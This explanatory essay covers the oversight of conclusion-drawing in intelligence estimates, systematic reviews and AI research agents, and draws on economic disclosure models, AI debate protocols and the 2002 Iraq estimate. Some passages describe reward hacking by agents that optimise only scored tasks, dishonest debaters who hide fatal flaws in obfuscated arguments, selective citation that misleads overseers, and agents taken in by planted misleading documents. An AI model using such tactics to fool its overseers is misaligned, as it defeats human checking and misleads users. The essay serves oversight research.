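# Overseeing the step that draws conclusions when only the evidence-gathering can be checked

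## How a wrong conclusion can rest on correct evidence

Large investigations usually divide the work between those who collect evidence and those who draw conclusions from it. Intelligence services, research teams that summarize medical trials, and AI systems that search the web and write reports all work this way. A *gatherer* is a person or AI agent that collects evidence and passes it on with its sources. A *synthesizer* is the person, panel or model that weighs what the gatherers found and states the conclusion. An *overseer* is a person or AI whose job is to catch errors anywhere in the process.

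Evidence-gathering is much easier to oversee than drawing conclusions. An *input check* tests one gathered item by asking whether the source exists, whether the quotation matches it, and whether the summary is faithful. This often takes minutes. To check whether a conclusion follows from all the evidence, the overseer has to weigh that evidence again and has no original to compare the answer to. Yet the conclusion is the part people use. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, lists financial analysis, regulatory research and due diligence as fields where users act on the agent's conclusion without rereading every source.

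### From question to conclusion

The pipeline starts with a question and a plan for answering it. Gatherers search for evidence and pass some of what they find to the synthesizer. The synthesizer draws a conclusion from it, and later events may show whether that conclusion was right.

The National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal product of such a pipeline in US intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the steps. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference to the agencies. One or more analysts then draft the text from human sources, intercepted signals, overhead surveillance and open publications. Agency officials coordinate the draft (line by line, according to Harvard's Belfer Center), and the agency heads approve it.

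A *systematic review* finds, appraises and combines all research on a question, using a method its authors fix in advance. In the handbook of Cochrane (2024), an organization that publishes such reviews in medicine, reviewers first set the scope and inclusion criteria, then search for studies, then collect data.

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* and found the same roles in each. An *orchestrator* directs the other agents, called *subagents*, and assembles the final report. Searcher subagents condense web pages, and researcher subagents turn the results into notes with citations.

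| | US intelligence estimate | Systematic review | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Executive officials, at times Congress | The review's authors or a funder | The user |
| Gatherer | Agencies that collect intelligence | Team members who find studies and extract their data | Searcher and researcher subagents |
| Synthesizer | Drafting analysts, with the agencies that coordinate the text | The review's authors | The orchestrator |
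| Overseer | Collection officers for the sourcing, agency heads for the whole | Editors and peer reviewers | The developer, the user or a second model |

The steps are less clearly divided in practice than in the table. On a small review team, the same people may extract the data and write the conclusion, and a researcher subagent that merges five pages into one note has already done some synthesis.

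### Why oversight collects at the gathering end

Each piece of gathered evidence is small and has a source to compare it with, and an overseer can check the pieces one at a time or check only a sample. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave this reasoning in *WebGPT*, which describes an early model that answered questions by browsing the web. They had people grade its answers, and they made the model supply references because judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. An unambiguous procedure is also easier to write for the narrower task, so graders agree more often.

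Other fields use similar checks. Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently, which reduces both mistakes and the influence of one person's biases. It also requires authors to compare the size and direction of each study's effects with the figures in the review, a check it calls "reasonably straightforward". For a US intelligence estimate finished in 2007, collection officers from the National Clandestine Service, the FBI and elsewhere reviewed the text for the reliability and proper use of its sourcing, according to the security site OODA Loop. The estimate's conclusion also got some scrutiny, since analysts could register dissents and two outside experts commented on the final text. The standard measure for deep research agents is citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support.

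Checking sources does help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study of people answering questions with ChatGPT. In 11 instances, a participant submitted a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these the participant had checked sources. But sources also raised participants' confidence just by being present, unless participants noticed something wrong with them. Readers can therefore come to trust a conclusion that nobody has tested because the report's citations have no visible errors.

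Checking more than the citations takes far longer. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepFact* that verifying a single claim in an AI research report can take several hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims.

### Four faults that pass every input check

A conclusion can be wrong because contrary evidence was left out, and an input check cannot reveal the omission because it examines only the evidence supplied. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which a cited study looks convincing to a reader who does not know that several other teams failed to replicate it. The study is real and the quotation is accurate. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own grading procedure rewarded this fault, because it gave the model an incentive to pick references that graders would find convincing, even if they did not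 represent the evidence fairly.

Nobody needs to intend the omission. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how it can grow out of ordinary searching. An early document supports the claim, the agent writes similar queries, opens more supporting results and stops before it reaches the counterevidence. Its report may then summarize everything it read quite faithfully. The right comparison is with the *evidence pool*, all the evidence available on the question, whether or not anyone read or used it. (Some authors use the words more narrowly. For Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, the pool is only what the agent fetched.)

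Xiao and colleagues also calculate how uncertain the average verdict remains when the agent cannot reach part of the pool. They score each document from −1 (fully against the claim) to +1 (fully for it) and average the scores over a fixed set of candidates. If the agent had no chance of opening 30% of the candidates, then even with perfect knowledge of the other 70%, the true average could lie anywhere in a range 0.6 wide.

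**Weighing the evidence wrongly.** The synthesizer has the contrary evidence, or enough of it, but gives it the wrong weight. Yu and colleagues found that some agents failed to reconcile conflicting sources and relied on those that they found early or that stood out. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, in which agents favored evidence they had encountered early or repeatedly. Repetition is especially risky because it looks like corroboration.

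A synthesizer can weigh all the evidence correctly, conclude that a claim is probably true, and then write that it is certainly true. Checking the evidence can't catch this error, because no gathered item contains the right degree of confidence for the conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites tests in which deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate-style questions.

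A conclusion can be wrong because it extends a correct finding beyond its scope. For example, a trial might find a drug safe in adults over twelve weeks, and the conclusion might call the drug safe without those limits. A strict citation checker may catch this, but the error is harder to see when a broad conclusion draws on forty narrow studies, each cited correctly. Cochrane tells review authors to take account of variation between studies because a review supports less general conclusions when effects differ, especially when they point in different directions. Huang and colleagues classify over-generalization and dropped qualifiers as errors of a separate generalization stage, after collection and analysis.

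### Three reports from one informant

The arithmetic of double counting is short. Suppose that before any reports arrive the odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Five reports come in. Each is accurate, and each is twice as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, each independent report doubles the odds:

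1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89%. Now suppose that three of the five reports come from one informant, who told the same story to three different officers. Those three reports together earn one doubling:

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

The odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. All five reports pass their input checks in both versions.

The second calculation assumes that the informant's later reports add nothing to the first. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the cases in between, for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and 1 if they are copies. A weight of 1.7 would put the odds in the example at about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%.

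So a blanket rule to count every source once can err in the other direction if it is applied without knowing how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave that rule to several language models. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 test cases, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without it.

The difference between 67% and 89% matters in practice. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties words to probabilities, and an analyst following it would call 67% "likely" and 89% "very likely". Leaving out evidence can distort the conclusion even more. If the evidence pool also held two unread reports, each independent of the rest and half as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, they would halve the odds twice, from 2 to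 1 down to 1 to 2. The probability would then be 33%, which the analyst would have to call "unlikely".

### Five places to put an audit

An *audit point* is a place in the pipeline that can be checked. The five audit points are the plan, the gathered items, the handover to the synthesizer, the conclusion and the later outcome.

To audit the plan, an overseer needs the original question, the search strategy and the rules for including evidence, all fixed before any results come in. The overseer can then ask whether the search would find contrary evidence if it existed, and can check later work for departures from the plan. Cochrane tells authors to follow the subgroup analyses specified in their protocol without unduly emphasizing particular findings, and an editor needs the protocol to enforce this.

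When checking the gathered evidence, the overseer needs to see each item next to its full source, because an excerpt can match the original word for word and still mislead when taken out of context. Hirsch and colleagues count this as a separate type of error.

Whoever draws the conclusion needs to know what the gatherers left out and which items share an origin, but a finished report rarely shows either. Cochrane has reviewers link multiple reports of the same study, which guards against the medical version of the informant problem. For language models, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that reliable aggregation requires information about provenance and dependence in addition to source labels. With AI agents, the overseer can in principle get much of this from the *trace log*, the record of what a system searched, read, ran and discarded before it wrote its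 report, but the log has to be unusually full. To correct for one-sided reading, Xiao and colleagues' method needs the complete list of candidate documents, the probability that the agent would select each one, and the probability that it would keep searching at each round. They had to replace an agent's search interface to record these. Human analysts can lack this information too. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that preparing an estimate consists mainly of compiling judgments from earlier products, so the drafters may receive other people's conclusions instead of the evidence.

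An overseer auditing the conclusion needs both the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion. ODNI's standards give a fair list of what to look for: how good the sources are, the reasons for uncertainty, a clear line between information and the analysts' own assumptions, plausible alternative explanations, and significant contrary information. Agents often leave too little information for this check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* objects that nobody can reconstruct how a current research agent weighed conflicting evidence or whether it considered another interpretation. *Independent re-synthesis* is a more demanding test, in which a second synthesizer draws a conclusion from the same evidence without seeing the first conclusion. If the two conclusions disagree, the overseer knows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both synthesizers may have worked from the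 same incomplete handover.

The later outcome helps check a conclusion only if the synthesizer made a claim that events can contradict, preferably a probability for a defined event by a given date. The outcome comes too late for the decision that the conclusion informed, and a single case is weak evidence of how well the synthesizer reasons. If the hypothesis in the example turns out to be true, the synthesizer who double counted and said 89% will look better than the one who correctly said 67%. Telling them apart requires a record of many such judgments.

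### Gathering fails too

Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in nearly every agent they tested, including the gatherers. A gatherer can also pass on a false source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, introduced credible-looking but misleading documents into the work of deep research agents and found that the agents could adopt the false conclusions. Defenses applied before or after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Such a document can pass a check that the source exists and was quoted correctly, so checking the evidence-gathering has to include some judgment of whether the source is trustworthy. The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as in the 2002 US estimate on Iraqi weapons, which combined some wrong reporting from human sources with too little warning about how uncertain the evidence was.

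An overseer with limited time must therefore divide checking between gathering and synthesis. The right split depends on where serious errors arise and how well checks at each audit point catch them.

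## Formal models of a reporter whose evidence can be verified

Since about 1980, economists have modeled a reporter who wants a listener to make a particular decision. The reporter can choose which evidence to show but cannot forge it without being detected. A synthesizer whose citations all pass their input checks is in much the same position, with the overseer as the listener. Computer scientists have since added models of arguments too long for the listener to follow. Each model specifies what the overseer must know before a given check can work.

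### When silence gives the reporter away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may hide any piece or describe it vaguely, but every statement must be true, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

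Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and the salesman can prove the exact grade. A salesman with a 10 will prove it, because a vaguer report would leave buyers unable to tell his product from worse ones. Once every salesman with a 10 does this, a silent salesman has a 9 at best, so a salesman with a 9 gains by proving his grade too. The same reasoning applies to 8s and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unraveling*.

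Milgrom's own proof compares the buyer's estimate of quality after the salesman's report with the estimate the buyer would form from the full data. The salesman could always show the full data, so the first estimate never falls below the second. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two estimates have the same average. They must therefore be equal in every case. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published it in 1981.

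The proof requires that the buyer can detect concealment, which, as Milgrom points out, in effect means the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose a reporter wants a treatment to look effective and shows records of four successful trials. If the listener knows there were ten trials, they can infer that the other six failed, because the reporter would have shown any success. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, four successes in n trials give an expected rate of (4 + 1)/(n + 2), which is 5/12, or 42%, for ten trials.

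Now suppose the listener knows only that the reporter ran either four trials or ten, with equal probability, and that the reporter shows every success and hides every failure. Exactly four successes have a probability of 1/5 in four trials and 1/11 in ten. After seeing four successes, the listener should therefore put 11/16 on four trials and 5/16 on ten, and the expected success rate is

11/16 × 5/6 + 5/16 × 5/12 ≈ 0.70

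The reporter has raised the estimate from 42% to 70% by hiding six failures. A reporter who really ran only four trials also gets 70%, even though the evidence justifies 83%, because that reporter has no document to prove that the other six never took place.

A more calculating reporter may also hide a success. If five of ten trials succeed, showing the fifth success would reveal that there were ten trials and lower the listener's estimate to 50%, so the reporter shows only four. A listener who expects this lowers the estimate for four successes to about 64%, still far above 42%.

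Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify N, but did not pursue it. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can withhold bad news when investors are unsure whether the managers have any news. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considered an arbitrator who sets compensation using verifiable submissions from a plaintiff and a defendant. Unraveling "has no force" in this setting because the arbitrator cannot verify how much the parties know, so the presence of an opposing party does not by itself ensure full disclosure.

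Knowing how many observations the salesman has, N, is not always enough. In Milgrom's second version, the buyer knows N but can take in only k observations. The salesman shows the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that each hidden one is no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer isn't fooled but learns much less than all N observations would reveal. The reader of a research report is in the same position when the agent opened three hundred pages and the report cites twenty, even if the reader knows the total.

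An overseer can make N known by using a protocol that fixes the number of trials before the results come in, or a trace log that records everything the synthesizer received. Market pressure may not produce either. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, a 2026 paper on AI products, argues that developers can win users with cues of trustworthiness rather than disclosures that make outputs easier to verify.

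### One check, and the reporter picks the item

Even an overseer with the complete list may have time to examine only one item properly. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out the best rule for a listener in this position. In one of their examples, a job applicant has two former employers. The new employer wants to hire applicants whose average performance across the two jobs was good enough, but can interview only one of the former employers.

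Suppose the applicant's two performances, x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the employer should hire when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The applicant knows both values and wants the job regardless. Half of all applicants should be hired, so without a check the employer is wrong half the time, whether it hires everyone or no one.

If the employer always checks x₁ and hires when it is at least 1/2, the error falls to 1/4. The employer wrongly hires applicants with x₁ of at least 1/2 but a sum below 1, and wrongly rejects those with x₁ below 1/2 but a sum of at least 1. In the square of possible applicants, each group forms a triangle with legs of 1/2 and an area of 1/8.

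The employer does better by letting the applicant choose the reference and setting a higher bar. Suppose the applicant gets the job by showing one value of at least z, where z is above 1/2. The rule wrongly rejects applicants whose values are both below z but add up to at least 1, and they fill a triangle with legs of 2z − 1. It wrongly accepts applicants with one value of at least z and another so low that the sum is below 1. They fill two triangles with legs of 1 − z. The total error is

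(2z − 1)²/2 + 2 × (1 − z)²/2

Its derivative is 6z − 4, so the error is smallest at z = 2/3. All three triangles then have legs of 1/3 and an area of 1/18, and the error is 3/18, or 1/6.

No other rule does better. Take a deserving applicant with values (0.60, 0.60) and two undeserving ones with (0.60, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.60). The other two can make any claim that the first makes to get hired. The second applicant then passes if the employer checks x₁, and the third passes if the employer checks x₂. The error probabilities of the three must therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein divide half of the square into such trios, so any rule misjudges at least a third of the applicants in that half, which is again 1/6 of all applicants.

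Randomized checking doesn't help in this example. If the applicant states both values and the employer tosses a coin to decide which to verify, every undeserving applicant can lie about one value and be accepted half the time, which gives an error of 1/4. But randomizing can help in their general model, especially when a single value reveals little. Suppose a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can examine just one of them. If each witness could tell any of ten stories, all equally likely, the best rule without randomization makes 9 errors in 100 combinations. The judge can cut this to an expected 5 by asking the suspect's lawyer to state both stories and then choosing at random which witness to examine.

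With two aspects, the listener never needs a randomizing device more complicated than a fair coin, and the best rule errs at most a third of the time. This bound follows from comparing two rules. If a share δ of cases deserves acceptance, rejecting everyone gives an error of δ, and the coin-toss check gives an error of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3.

The witness case matches synthesis more closely, because whether two reports contradict each other or share an origin depends on both reports. An overseer with time for only one check should therefore have the synthesizer commit to a full account of the evidence before anyone draws the item to check. If the synthesizer may nominate its best evidence, as in the hiring case, the overseer should hold that item to a higher standard than an average one.

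### Rewarding the part that can be scored

The models so far assume that the evidence already exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask how an agent divides effort between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In the main version, how hard the agent finds the work depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided. Any bonus for the measured task alone then draws all the effort to that task. If the unmeasured task is essential, and the agent will do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be the better contract even when a good objective measure of the other task exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

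A pipeline that scores only the evidence-gathering gives its agents the same incentive. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI. Each dimension of quality has a true value w to the designer, and the evaluation assigns a reward r to each dimension it covers. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent acts as if a covered dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one had only (1 − λ)w.

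Suppose an agent's developer rewards accurate citations and nothing else. Assume that gathering and synthesis matter equally, that r and w are both 1, and that quality rises with the square root of effort. The developer would want the effort split evenly, but the agent splits it in proportion to the squares of the weights it places on the two tasks. Synthesis therefore gets 20% of the effort at λ = 0.5 and about 1% at λ = 0.9.

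Wang and Huang also prove that evaluations cover a smaller share of the dimensions of quality as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something new to get right. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and twenty give at least 210. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would drop from about 91% coverage to 48%. The number of pairs of evidence items grows in the same way. Forty gathered items need forty input checks, but they form 780 pairs, and the two items in any pair might duplicate or contradict each other.

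This result concerns only how an agent divides a fixed budget of effort, so an agent with ten times the computing power may still put more into synthesis than its predecessor did. It also assumes that the covered dimensions are fixed, but an overseer who audits a random tenth of conclusions gives the agent some reason to work on all of them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests another remedy: putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. A developer could then hold the gatherers to strict citation scores without applying those scores to the synthesizer. Splitting a research agent into subagents and an orchestrator achieves this only if the developer also trains them on separate rewards.

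### Flaws that nobody can locate

A listener who can see every piece of evidence may still be unable to follow the argument built on it. AI safety researchers study this problem through *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In a *consultancy*, the judge must accept or reject a single model's answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found judges less accurate in consultancies than in debates when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

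In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check directly. The method relies on an opponent who can find the flaw. But in debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

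Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of those two claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range in the same way.

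Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and argues that it implies the answer. Either the subclaim or the implication is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. In their formal version, each repetition doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one false. After ten repetitions there are 1,024 steps, and a randomly chosen step has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

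An honest opponent of a flawed argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest opponent can also say of a sound argument. A judge can't identify the flawed argument by its length either, since the honest physics arguments had about thirty steps, with less than half of each argument written out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail.

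Barnes and Christiano did find a fix for a simpler trick that is closer to the faults of a research report. A debater can make a series of true claims that together suggest something false, and an opponent who has to attack a single claim has no false one to attack. They added a question that the opponent could contest instead: given everything stated in this round, which answer is better? An audit of the conclusion needs the same question, separate from the checks on individual items.

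### Pricing the doubt instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier job. A prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. A human judges the final subclaim.

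Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob assigns each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she repeats the trick inside that subclaim, his error falls to 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from the confusion, and Bob wins without locating the flaw.

But Bob could defeat honest arguments in the same way, by casting a little doubt on everything. The protocol therefore protects only arguments that are *stable*. In an argument with stability ρ, the main claim has at most a ρε chance of changing if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favorable studies, or a sixth of all studies, to be wrong, so ρ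 is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

False arguments lose on average even when they are unstable. True arguments that depend on many delicate steps can lose as well, so what the protocol gives up is usefulness. Several other assumptions matter:

- Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she uses, and the human must judge the smallest claims correctly.
- Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, the exponential factor alone is about a billion.
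- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong.
- The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him requires already knowing the right answers. Training would have to find him some other way.

The theory is also still changing. In a July 2026 version, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

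*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. In its protocol, Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or draws one subclaim at random to examine further. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field are correct and support her. If the majority doesn't support her, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported, so one random draw from her favorable papers exposes a false one with probability at least 1/4. Ten draws would miss it about 6% of the time. If she claims a majority of 50 out of 99, one bad paper would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

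Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. The calculation is useful to an overseer even without a debate. A conclusion needs more checks when the evidence is more evenly split, and a narrow majority may require checking every paper. Each check must also establish that the paper is correct, which goes beyond an ordinary input check. The list of papers must be complete too, because if Alice drops the contrary studies before the count begins, every paper Bob draws will pass.

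### Motive, knowledge and the place to check

All of these models except the multitask model assume a reporter who wants a particular answer. A research agent that stops searching too early may have no such aim, and a skeptical listener can then overcorrect. If an agent opened four of the ten trials at random and all four were successes, the best estimate is 83%, and the skeptic's 42% is far too low. The overseer therefore needs to know how the agent chose what to read as well as how much it left out. The multitask model assumes only that behavior responds to the score, so it fits trained AI systems more easily.

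Most of the models also assume that the listener knows how to combine the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein's employer knows that the two performances must add up to 1. In Li and colleagues' protocol, all parties agree in advance on the rule that turns answers about subclaims into an answer about the main claim. An overseer who doubts how the synthesizer weighted conflicting studies has no agreed rule to apply, so random checks of the studies cannot show whether the weighting is right.

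| Model | What drives the reporter | What the overseer must know | Audit point it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure game | Looking as good as possible | How much evidence the reporter holds | The plan and the handover |
| One-check persuasion | Winning acceptance, deserved or not | How the parts determine the right answer | The gathered items, after a full account from the synthesizer |
| Multitask model | The score | Which work the score leaves out | The conclusion |
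| Prover-estimator debate | Winning the debate | Whether small errors could overturn the argument | The conclusion and the reasoning behind it |

None of these models relies on the later outcome, but a record of outcomes could provide the measure of synthesis that the multitask model lacks.

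## Official inquiries into intelligence estimates

In October 2002, as Congress debated going to war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the United States invaded in March 2003, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, calls this perhaps the most studied intelligence failure since Pearl Harbor. The official inquiries into it are useful here because the investigators could see much of the evidence behind the estimate, which readers of a finished report almost never can.

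### Rereading the evidence

The fullest account of the estimate itself is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). In June 2003 the agencies gave the committee about 15,000 pages of assessments and the source reports behind them. Committee staff, many of them former analysts, read every report to see how the analysts had reached their conclusions. When they judged an assessment unsupported, they asked the agencies for more supporting evidence. They also asked for anything that contradicted the agencies' analysis, such as reports that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons. Over twelve months they made almost 100 further requests, received another 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people.

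The request for contrary evidence went out in late October. In early November the agencies replied that they were working on it and had found six more volumes of material supporting their assessments. The contrary material followed at the end of the month. Jervis finds the difficulty unsurprising, because an agency has no simple way to search its files for things its sources did not see.

The committee's staff tried to disregard postwar discoveries until they had finished with the prewar material. In reviewing the weapons judgments, the committee asked only whether the reporting supported them. It postponed the question of their accuracy until the Iraq Survey Group, the team searching Iraq for weapons, finished its work. Elsewhere the committee noted that an analyst can be completely wrong despite being skillful, or completely right despite being careless. The review comes close to independent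 re-synthesis, except that the staff had read the original conclusions and knew that nobody had yet found the weapons.

### What the reports supported

The committee concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no adequate support in it.

| Judgment in the estimate | What the reporting showed | Committee's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program | Purchases of equipment that also had ordinary military or industrial uses, none of it for suspected nuclear sites; nuclear scientists still at their old workplaces | Not supported |
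| Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons | The ability to make them, attempts to buy usable materials, and gaps in Iraq's account of its old stocks | Overstated |
| Most of the biological program is larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war | Renovated facilities and research with possible weapons uses; mobile laboratories described mainly by one source | Not supported |
| Iraq is developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological agents | A small drone program, but no report that Iraq meant to use it this way | Overstated |
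| Iraq is continuing to develop prohibited ballistic missiles | Reporting that matched the judgment | Reasonable |

For chemical and biological weapons, the main fault was that analysts presented what they thought as what they knew. Most of what they knew about Iraq's programs dated from before 1991. The committee accepted that analysts could reasonably think Iraq had kept some weapons, given its record of deceiving inspectors. An overseer could have checked every source report against its summary without finding the error, because the error was in the conclusion, which said that Iraq "has" these weapons.

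Some of the bias entered before any evidence arrived. The guidance for officers who ran human sources was written on the assumption that Iraq had banned weapons. It directed them to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether they existed. Analysts and collectors then tended to dismiss sources who denied the weapons programs as lying or ignorant, and to value sources who described them. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at an institute the estimate had named, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. An audit of the plan could have caught the one-sided collection guidance months before anyone drafted a conclusion.

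### Doubts that disappeared between layers

The committee used the term *layering* for basing an assessment mainly on earlier assessments, with little new reporting. It considered this a legitimate way to connect scattered information as long as analysts carry forward the doubts in the earlier assessments, which they had not done in the chemical weapons section.

That section began with a tanker truck, which analysts took as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred, largely from this, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on these suspected shipments to infer that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year.

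Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was right. The whole chain would then hold with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

A reader who saw only the last step, and took the assessment beneath it as fact, would believe the conclusion at 70%. (Iraq could also have had such a stockpile without any of these inferences being right, but the chain would deserve no credit for that.)

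Each paper may faithfully summarize the previous one, so an input check can pass at every layer. The overseer has to trace a judgment back to reports that are not themselves judgments. Managers often approved an analysis without having read the raw intelligence behind it, and they often edited a senior analyst's work without reviewing its substance.

### The aluminum tubes

Much of the case that Iraq had revived its nuclear program depended on an order for aluminum tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them, made from a very strong alloy. The tubes might serve as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. A day later the Department of Energy, whose analysts were the government's nuclear experts, judged another use more likely.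 By May they had found that Iraq had bought similar tubes before to make 81-millimeter rockets.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced this dispute in detail and found errors, some of which an input check could catch. A July 2001 assessment asserted that the tubes matched a centrifuge design published in the 1950s by the engineer Gernot Zippe. In fact, their walls were more than three times as thick as in any of Zippe's designs, and the tubes were more than twice as long. A CIA analyst told the committee's staff that almost every country Iraq approached had said it could not make tubes to such exact specifications. Asked for evidence, the analyst produced six reports, only one of which described a manufacturer that had said this.

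Catching other errors required knowledge from outside the file. The Army's center for ground weapons judged the tubes highly unlikely to be for rockets, but its analyst did not know about the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying and that used the same alloy and dimensions. The staff also pointed out that Iraq would need 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings to turn the tubes into 32,000 centrifuge rotors, and no report showed it looking for them. To notice this, an overseer has to ask what else would be happening if the conclusion were true.

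The CIA also controlled who could challenge its analysis. It tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department, and one of its analysts told the staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." On September 16, 2002, the agency gave a stack of data and analysis to outside contractors, whom the Energy Department had not briefed. They delivered a supportive paper the next day. The contractors worked from evidence the CIA had selected, so their paper was not an independent second opinion, though it may have looked like one.

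The final estimate included dissents from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The Energy Department nevertheless agreed, for reasons unrelated to the tubes, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Jervis notes that nobody drafting the estimate explored those reasons, because the department had already endorsed the conclusion. If those reasons were weak, the department's agreement added little support for the conclusion.

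### Nineteen days, then a public version

Work on the estimate began on September 12, 2002. The officer in charge circulated a draft on September 23, met with the agencies' analysts on September 25 and had the final text approved on October 1. An estimate normally takes three to six months. To save time, the National Intelligence Council skipped the usual peer review and the panel of outside experts. Its vice chairman told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have supplied "an amen chorus."

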